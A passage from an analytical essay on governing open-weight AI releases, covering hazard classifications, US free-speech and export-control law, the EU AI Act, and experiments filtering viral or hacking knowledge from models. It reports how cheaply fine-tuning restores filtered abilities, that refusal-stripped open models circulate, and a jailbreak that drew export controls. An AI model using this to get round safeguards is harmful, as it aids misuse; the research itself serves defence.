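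Calling weights a product hazard directs attention to who gains from a release, which a developer needs to estimate anyway. It also avoids the question of whether weights are true, which doesn't apply to them any more than it does to a rootkit. The label is based on how much skill users need, so it has become more apt as agents have reduced that requirement.

The "product hazard" label has two problems. First, a rootkit has few innocent uses, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for harm in the same sense that they can use a web browser for harm. Without some threshold for how much harm the software adds, nearly all useful software becomes a product hazard. Second, the label fits the cryptography case poorly. Ovadya and Whittlestone associate product hazards with the unskilled and the idly curious, but expert researchers found the weaknesses with their models' help. Publishing the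 weights of such a model might help hostile experts most, and a test of minimal skill would miss them.

A third group would drop the language of information hazards and describe open weights as a spreading technology. People don't call a DNA printer an information hazard, although its design might be one. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), a thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, says that sharing AI software contributes to "AI proliferation", a phrase borrowed from arms control. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five developments that make AI less visible to regulators and harder to control, including open-weight models, small models and decentralized computing. This approach easily explains why the user's understanding doesn't matter. It also leads to useful questions about who has the ability and what else they need, including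 chips, which remain physical and scarce.

Its weakness is that weights don't spread like other technology. Governments can count centrifuges and inspect the factories that make them, and a state that gives one away has one fewer. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no way even to ensure that all copies of a published model receive safety updates. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for non-proliferation but covers weights under information security. Anyone who wants to stop weights from spreading still has to control information, at least until the file reaches a computer that can run it.

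The remaining option is to treat a release as a bundle, with Bostrom's data, idea, attention and template hazards each covering part of it. The running system is a product, and any new attack it finds is another data hazard. Bostrom already allows one publication to create several hazards, and Wiggershaus's point about words such as "program" suggests that looking for the single nature of a "model" may be a mistake.

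AI researchers think about their own work in similar terms. In *Artifacts vs Insights*, Stevens advises them that a paper usually offers an artifact, such as a model or dataset, and a few insights that others can apply. Treating a release as a bundle of hazards is also practical because a developer can respond to each one separately, for instance by launching without publicity or leaving a method out of the paper.

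Assessing each part of a release separately can go wrong when the parts strengthen one another, because a developer could approve every part and still make a dangerous release. Cottier (2022), who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, describes a "diffusion cascade" in which publishing datasets, smaller models, tools and details of method speeds up the spread of the main model. Ovadya and Whittlestone make a related point about research that looks harmless until someone combines it with other research.

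The bundle also includes the model's general ability, which remains after a developer has accounted for the memorized text, the publicity and the rest. This item is very large and hard to label, and it is what most people worry about. Product hazard is probably the best existing label, provided that the category is widened to cover skilled users as well as novices, and tools that discover hazards as well as tools that apply known ones. With both changes, the category would differ considerably from the one Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed, and a critic could fairly say that it deserves a new name.

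## How courts and export rules classify code and weights

A judge ruling on a ban has to classify the banned file, even if researchers leave the name of the hazard open. In the United States, much depends on whether the file is speech, because the First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Officials can therefore restrict a machine much more easily than an essay. Software was hard to classify this way long before anyone published a language model, because a programmer can read a program and a computer can run it.

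### Encryption programs and a DVD decoder

In the 1990s, Americans needed the government's permission to send strong encryption software abroad. The State Department refused permission to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, for both an encryption program and the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

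Source code is the text a programmer writes, and object code is the ones and zeros a compiler makes from it. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code. It later withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, but it never did. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although courts and programmers still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show how computers work. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not ask whether anyone was using a particular program to express something. They left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court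 to weigh the government's reasons.

A court can call code speech and still let the government regulate it. If a law restricts code because of what the code does, rather than the ideas in it, judges usually apply a test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Most laws aimed at a message face a tougher test, strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

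*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) applied the milder test. Eric Corley had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and a copyright statute prohibited posting such programs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code could convey information to another programmer, so the First Amendment applied. But the statute targeted only the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, which the court held was not speech. Corley lost, although he could have published an essay on the weaknesses of DVD encryption.

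### Defense Distributed's gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The company first sued the State Department, which had used export controls to get the files taken off the internet. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to block the department while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The two sides settled in 2018.

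*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey then passed a law in 2018 making it a crime to give residents digital files that could program a printer to make a firearm, unless those residents are licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the fullest recent treatment of code as speech by a US appeals court.

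Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous panel in February 2026, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but only if the person claiming protection shows that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use, while a program can make something happen without expressing anything. Krause also cited the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it. Almost any act conveys information about itself, so conveying information can't be enough to make an act speech.

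Defense Distributed argued that its files were "mere information stores" that do not run on their own. The court answered that not all information is covered, and cited a ruling that contrasts a book about mushrooms with an aeronautical chart. Readers of the book take in the author's ideas and can disagree with them, while pilots rely on the chart as they would a compass, so the chart is more like a physical product.

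In place of a general rule, the Third Circuit told lower courts to consider several facts together:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- the purpose for which it operates
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint described the files too vaguely for the judges to apply this test, and the company had turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough.

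In a petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response and the state filed its opposition on 25 November 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court has not yet announced whether it will take the case.

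### Whether weights are speech

No US court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. The Munich and London copyright judgments addressed a different question, what a model contains.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that *Bernstein* doesn't help someone who wants to publish weights. People write source code partly for one another, but weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. For example, anyone can guess what this line does:

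if temperature > 30: print("hot")

A small network that had learned the same rule might store it as 1.7, −0.4 and 12.2, and an engineer would learn nothing from reading those numbers. Weights are less informative to a reader than object code, which is at least compiled from source code that somebody wrote and understood.

One reply is that weights resemble scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph. People can't learn much by reading either one, yet most would be troubled by a ban on publishing the seismograph data. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, but answers that they are mainly used to run a model, not to describe anything.

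This answer works for a typical download but is weaker for others. A developer who publishes a model for interpretability researchers is communicating with fellow specialists, as with Corley's program. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the same file could be speech when released for research but only a tool when released for chatbot users. One posting on Hugging Face serves both groups, which makes the distinction difficult for a court to apply.

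A Lawfare essay argues more ambitiously that language models are "models of expressive activity" and so have a claim to count as pure speech, protected by strict scrutiny. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Being made out of speech doesn't seem enough to make a model speech, since a spam filter is also a statistical summary of what people write and few would call it speech.

Advocates can also rely on the rights of the people who use a model. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that a limit on weights might similarly violate users' rights. He thinks it would not violate most users' rights, because they can use a closed model online. But someone who wants to write in private, or in a language that closed models handle badly, may have no good substitute for open weights. The Supreme Court has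 also protected the materials used for speech, striking down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983.

The argument from users depends on whether a model's answers are speech, which courts have only begun to consider. Weisburd's *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* identifies the first significant decision as a May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against a chatbot company. Judge Conway declined to hold that the output was speech, and wrote that the company had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes the decision as contrary to law and logic.

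In *Corley*, the Second Circuit distinguished programs that convey something to a user's mind from programs that a user merely sets running. A similar distinction could apply to what models produce. A chatbot's essay can reasonably be called speech because a person reads it and decides what to make of it, but that reasoning is harder to apply to an agent's commands, which go straight to another machine. As people use models more as agents, the argument that weights are a tool for expression will cover a smaller share of what the models do.

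Even if courts found that weights are speech, a safety law aimed at a model's abilities might well survive intermediate scrutiny. Neither *Junger* nor *Corley* applied strict scrutiny to limits on publishing code, although *The Open Weight Paradox* claims that courts have consistently done so. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that critics said would hamper the distribution of weights. Its authors disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that the free speech objection was "quite weak".

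If weights are speech, licensing is the form of regulation most likely to be struck down, because a rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication threatened grave and imminent harm. That might be feasible for a bomb design, but it would be hard for a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody has found yet.

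CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the government that it may need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left little room to regulate open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. This seems prudent, since a single adverse ruling could undo a system without them.

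### The January 2025 rule and published weights

Export control avoids some of these questions because it starts from a list of things that need a licence to leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the list. Each entry's code gives the subject area and the type of item, with separate letters for equipment, software and "technology" (information needed to develop, make or use something).

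In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights as information rather than software. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but handing over object code does not. This part of export law therefore places the most restrictions on code that people can read, which is the code that free speech law protects most. 4E091 grouped weights with this readable material, although nobody can read them.

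The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K3, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to exceed that threshold. The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains.

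The rule did not cover published weights, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its position later. The exemption also matched a much older principle in the export regulations, which do not apply to most unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, for instance on a public website. The principle protects journals and conferences, and it spares officials from trying in vain to control what every foreign government can already read.

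Publication could therefore lift the control in two ways. A company could publish its own model, after which nobody needed a licence for it. It could also free other people's models, because the rule did not control any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. If C is a closed model's training compute and C_open is that of the most advanced published model, the model needed a licence only if

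C > max(10²⁶, C_open)

A company that keeps a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on its own servers needs a licence to send the weights abroad. If a competitor then publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the first company no longer needs a licence, even though its own model has not changed.

This makes some sense in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Guarding a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. But compute is an imperfect measure of ability, so an inefficiently trained open model could have lifted the controls on a much more capable closed one. The rule also put the lightest burden on open release, which spreads weights furthest and which nobody can undo.

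Regulators can make exceptions to the principle, as they did for gun files. A 2020 Commerce Department rule keeps files for printing firearms under export control even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to insert into a printer. The exception depends on how much work the recipient still has to do, much as the product hazard label does. Officials could write a similar exception for weights that are ready to run, but it would invite a First Amendment challenge and would not affect copies already abroad.

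The rule on weights never took effect in practice. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a replacement but gave no date or details.

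The list had no entry for weights, according to a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The general regulations still apply to unpublished weights. A company can't send them to embargoed countries or to certain banned recipients without a licence, and officials can impose further requirements by letter. Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026.

### The order against Anthropic's models

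*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what followed as a de facto licensing system. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government's action against Anthropic later that month made the framework voluntary in name only, because developers had seen what officials could do. Four months later, the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

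On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

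The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get Fable 5 to help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

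The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the power to send an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. He considers the authority plausible, but its strength depends on what the department was controlling.

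A control on the weights is the easiest to justify, because they are a definite item of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left foreign customers free to keep using the models. It would have affected the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the jailbreak.

The department could instead have been controlling the models' answers. Instructions for a cyberattack may count as technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information needed to develop or use controlled tools. That would support a ban on particular answers, but to cut off every foreigner, including those who want help with a cover letter, officials would have to show that the company's filters could not be trusted. The Harvard Law Review essay also argues that dangerous answers do not exist until someone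 asks for them, and that BIS has previously taken the view that potential access to technology alone is not a release of it.

The broadest reading is that using a model over the internet is itself an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it targeted mere usage. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that the power did not already exist. A critic quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* objects that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, called the controls a further step in the administration's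 "war on Anthropic". It also called earlier sanctions against the company unconstitutional retaliation for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans.

No court ruled on any of this, because the department withdrew its restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter in which the department first allowed listed trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing the restrictions, it removed those that remained, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

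The same letter would probably have had no force against published weights, since the regulations do not apply to them. A government that can halt a closed model within hours may therefore have no comparable power over an equally capable open one. Even without this gap in the rules, published weights would be hard to recall once copied. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because the largest models need so much hardware.

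### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act also favors open models by exempting all but the most powerful from some of its requirements. The Act applies to general-purpose models whether developers supply them by download or through an online service. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 excuses them from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

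The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the ground that such releases are already transparent. Publishing the architecture and instructions provides much of the information the documentation would, but publishing the weights adds less because nobody can read them.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. By the same estimate as before, a network with 104 billion active parameters would pass this threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a tenth of what the American rule required. Publishing a model doesn't remove these duties, so the EU avoids the American rule's odd result.

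The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a risky model, but the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the duties help mainly before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models that reviews European regulation, concludes that existing frameworks are not equipped to deal with the resulting risks.

### The classification each regime adopts

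These officials' rules correspond fairly well to researchers' positions, although none of the officials was applying Bostrom's typology. The January 2025 rule treated weights as a data hazard. It listed them as sensitive information, restricted who could receive the file, and stopped applying once the information was public.

The order against Anthropic is closer to treating a model as a product hazard, because it restricted the use of a running system whose weights the customers never had. The AI Act also regulates models as products, using a compute threshold rather than a judgment of how much skill a misuser needs. The Third Circuit's test is closest to treating a release as a bundle, because a judge could find that a file communicates ideas to one recipient and only performs a function for another.

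American export law currently puts published weights in none of these categories. It treats them like a journal article that anyone may read, so the developer decides, before publishing, what the model should be able to do.

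## Removing the dangerous part before release

Scientists can cut the dangerous part of a paper and publish the rest. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well one model's safeguard holds up, omits details from its methods section and makes its code available only on request, but still reports the result. A developer can't make the same cut in a file of weights, because no passage in the file holds the dangerous ability. The nearest equivalents are to withhold another part of the release or to change what the model can do before publishing it.

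### Holding back a piece of the release

Microsoft's researchers withheld the code that generates text when they published DialoGPT. Shevlane objects that no amount of "how to" information allows only the good uses. Withholding something works only if the harmful use needs it and the good uses don't. The missing code failed this test because the chatbot needed it for polite replies as much as for offensive ones.

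Shevlane adds that a developer who shares details only with trusted people relies on all of them to keep quiet, and can't take the details back if other people later publish tools that make those details more dangerous.

The argument is very strong against withholding code, but weaker against changing the model. Designing a more dangerous virus presumably takes some knowledge of viruses that designing an enzyme for washing powder does not. If a developer could leave out only that knowledge, the release would allow most of the good uses and hinder the bad one. Whether knowledge can be separated this neatly has to be tested by experiment, and the answer seems to differ by subject.

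### Three places to intervene

A developer can act before the model learns something dangerous or afterwards. Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training data. After training, the developer can try to remove an ability, which researchers call "unlearning", for instance by training the model further until it does badly on the subject. The developer can also leave the ability alone and train the model to refuse requests that call for it.

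Filtering lasts longest because the other two methods leave much of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Refusal training isn't designed to remove it, so the model may still reveal it. Giving a filtered model the missing ability takes suitable training material and more computing.

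A practical drawback of filtering is that the developer must choose what to leave out before training starts. The developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run, and correcting it may mean retraining the model from scratch.

With a newer technique, the developer concentrates knowledge of a dangerous subject in a small group of parameters during training, then deletes that group before release. This is closer to cutting a passage from a paper than earlier methods are. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out that the technique yields two models from one training run, so a developer could offer the complete one only to trusted users. Filtering the training data remains the usual choice for biology models.

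### Viral proteins and the ESM-2 models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the most detailed test of filtering in biology. They trained protein language models of the ESM-2 design in five sizes, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and an ESM-2 model learns by guessing hidden letters in the string. At each size, the researchers trained one model on the full collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences and others on copies without viral proteins.

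The exclusions were nested, so each broader filter removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| Proteins left out | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

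At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained models only on the full collection and with the two broadest filters.

They then gave every model three tasks. The most basic was guessing hidden letters, scored by average error (the natural logarithm of perplexity). For the 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest raised it by 0.161, which means the typical probability of the correct letter fell by about 10% and 15%. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the error only about 1.6 times as much. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 in either direction at any model size, which changes the typical probability by less than 1%.

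Another task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Filtering made no clear difference to the smaller models, but it lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

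Another test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points. Its precision on other proteins rose by 0.6 points.

The effect of filtering grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral mutations, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will recover whatever a filter removes, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

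The damage varied so much across viruses that the average loss is a poor guide to the loss for any particular one. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's decline at guessing letters. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. For the family that includes influenza, those predictions barely changed. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. A model that would otherwise be good at every kind of virus might therefore lose more.

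Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. These are the computing costs for guessing letters, the slowest task to recover, after the broadest filter. The researchers give the amount of computation for each model size and price it at $4 an hour for an H100, a data-centre GPU. The dollar figures for the smaller models use the same rate.

| Parameters | Cost of restoring the performance |
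|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Training the largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 3 billion × 315 billion). Restoring its performance took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, less than half a percent as many. At the same prices, training the model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000. The published weights would therefore save someone nearly all of the computing, even though the developer had filtered the data.

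The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But they are extrapolating far beyond the five sizes they tested, with one training run for each combination of size and filter. They trained their models for less time than the original ESM-2 models, and they expect longer training to increase the effect of filtering. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate danger from such scores.

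The researchers recognized that their main result could be an information hazard. They published it because they thought people should know that other safeguards are needed, but they withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, which the paper doesn't need to make that point. Readers of a paper about a weakness that takes little to exploit still learn that the weakness exists, so withholding materials in this way leaves Bostrom's idea hazard in place.

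### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of open biology models were already filtering their data. The genome model Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, with viruses that infect eukaryotes left out. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues tested whether the exclusion had worked in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function. It performed about as well as the leading models of its kind on bacterial and human proteins.

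According to Black and colleagues, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed sequences unique to viruses, and those on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins, from its training data. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues report that the filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

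Fine-tuning has recovered part of what Evo 2 lacked, but the measured gain was small. Black and colleagues report that, in the experiment Bloomfield and colleagues describe, Evo 2's median perplexity on the viruses kept back for testing fell from 3.83 to 3.55, where guessing evenly among the four DNA bases gives 4. A comparison model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

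The result on immune escape was clearer but still modest. Given two mutations of the COVID-19 virus, only one of which helps the virus escape immunity, the fine-tuned Evo 2 picked the right one about 59% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a specialized tool was right 80% of the time. Someone who wanted only this ability would do better with the specialized tool, although a general model might help with many other tasks that the researchers didn't test.

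Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a larger recovery on a different task. About 29 hours of computing on an H100, or some $115 at the price above, raised Evo 2's correlation with measured mutation effects in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. That brought it close to a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Neither team could say how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter, because no unfiltered version exists. The ESM-2 experiment allows such a comparison because its researchers trained models with and without the filter.

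### What filtering does for language models

Training data is harder to filter for language models than for protein models, because text about a dangerous subject doesn't come with a label. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biology and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without it. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". One version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training documents. In a more careful version, a small model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the ones that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

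The researchers tested the models for knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. On a version of the test that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards, added after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

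Ten thousand steps offers limited protection. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100, about the same as for their largest protein model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Filtering is far more durable than the alternatives, but the alternatives are very weak.

A filtered model can also use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what the filter withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. This is reasonable for a single fact, but a novice may need a model's help to combine twenty passages and see which ones matter. An unlearning method stopped models from using supplied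 passages, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, though no combination withstood every attack.

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents, such as the details of an unusual laboratory technique. It works badly on general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, because these don't require special facts. Some researchers have found that models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had not learned to recognize it. Results also vary for knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and suggest that the results depend largely on how a developer does the filtering.

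### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

Moonshot AI applied the idea to computer security in October 2026, when it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

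The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The same model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of the AI Security Institute's test networks.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered version of Moonshot's model would have beaten that score, but the released version did not. The cuts therefore achieved Moonshot's aim, although the released model is still a very capable hacking tool.

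Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a mistake in a program already has much of the ability needed to exploit it. Even if a developer removed every document about attacks, the model could still learn how programs fail from the remaining material on programming. Removing that material too would ruin the product. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, with offensive hacking and defensive security as their example of closely intertwined abilities.

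Shevlane's argument therefore holds up well for hacking and less well for proteins. Even with proteins, the separation is cleaner on a test than in medicine. Filtering out viral proteins leaves a model nearly complete for enzyme designers, but it removes knowledge that vaccine designers need to predict how those proteins behave. Black and colleagues warn that limiting a model's knowledge of viruses may slow vaccine design, particularly in a pandemic.

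### Whether missing data and skill protect the weights

The $80 pays only for computing, and a defender of filtering can argue that computing was never the main obstacle. To restore a missing ability, a person also needs the material that the developer left out and has to know how to use it. The material may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in documents and test questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to prepare. Dangerous text might be harder to collect, since few people know enough to write or even recognize it.

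The protein experiments give this reply some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the damage stayed largely within those families, so data about other viruses did little to make up for the missing data. Wei and colleagues found something similar in Evo 2. Withholding a single species gave almost no protection, because a model that had learned about close relatives reached normal performance on that species in under an hour of GPU time. Withholding a whole genus, a wider group of related species, worked much better. In one of two cases, a far longer attempt to restore performance brought no significant improvement. If the data for a whole group of viruses stayed private, a model might remain weak on that group even in the hands of someone with a large computing budget.

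It is too late to restrict the data for most viruses. The ESM-2 researchers left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows down or deters people who want to misuse a model but does not block them. Controls on data, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, could still matter for unpublished measurements, including measurements of what mutations do. These controls would also be imperfect. In the ESM-2 experiment, some of the lost performance on viral mutations came back without any viral data, though a clear gap remained.

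Lack of skill is a weaker protection than lack of data, and it is getting weaker. Fine-tuning a large model used to require an engineer. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this expertise a fragile barrier because AI companies are openly trying to build models that automate AI research. If an agent can do the engineering, its user needs little more than money. The agent might refuse, but the user can choose an open model whose refusals somebody has already removed.

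Both obstacles also have to stop everyone, because one person who restores an ability can publish the altered file. People already routinely publish models with their refusals removed. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Restored knowledge of dangerous viruses might spread less freely, because far fewer people want it and someone who went to the trouble of collecting secret data would have reasons to keep the result private.

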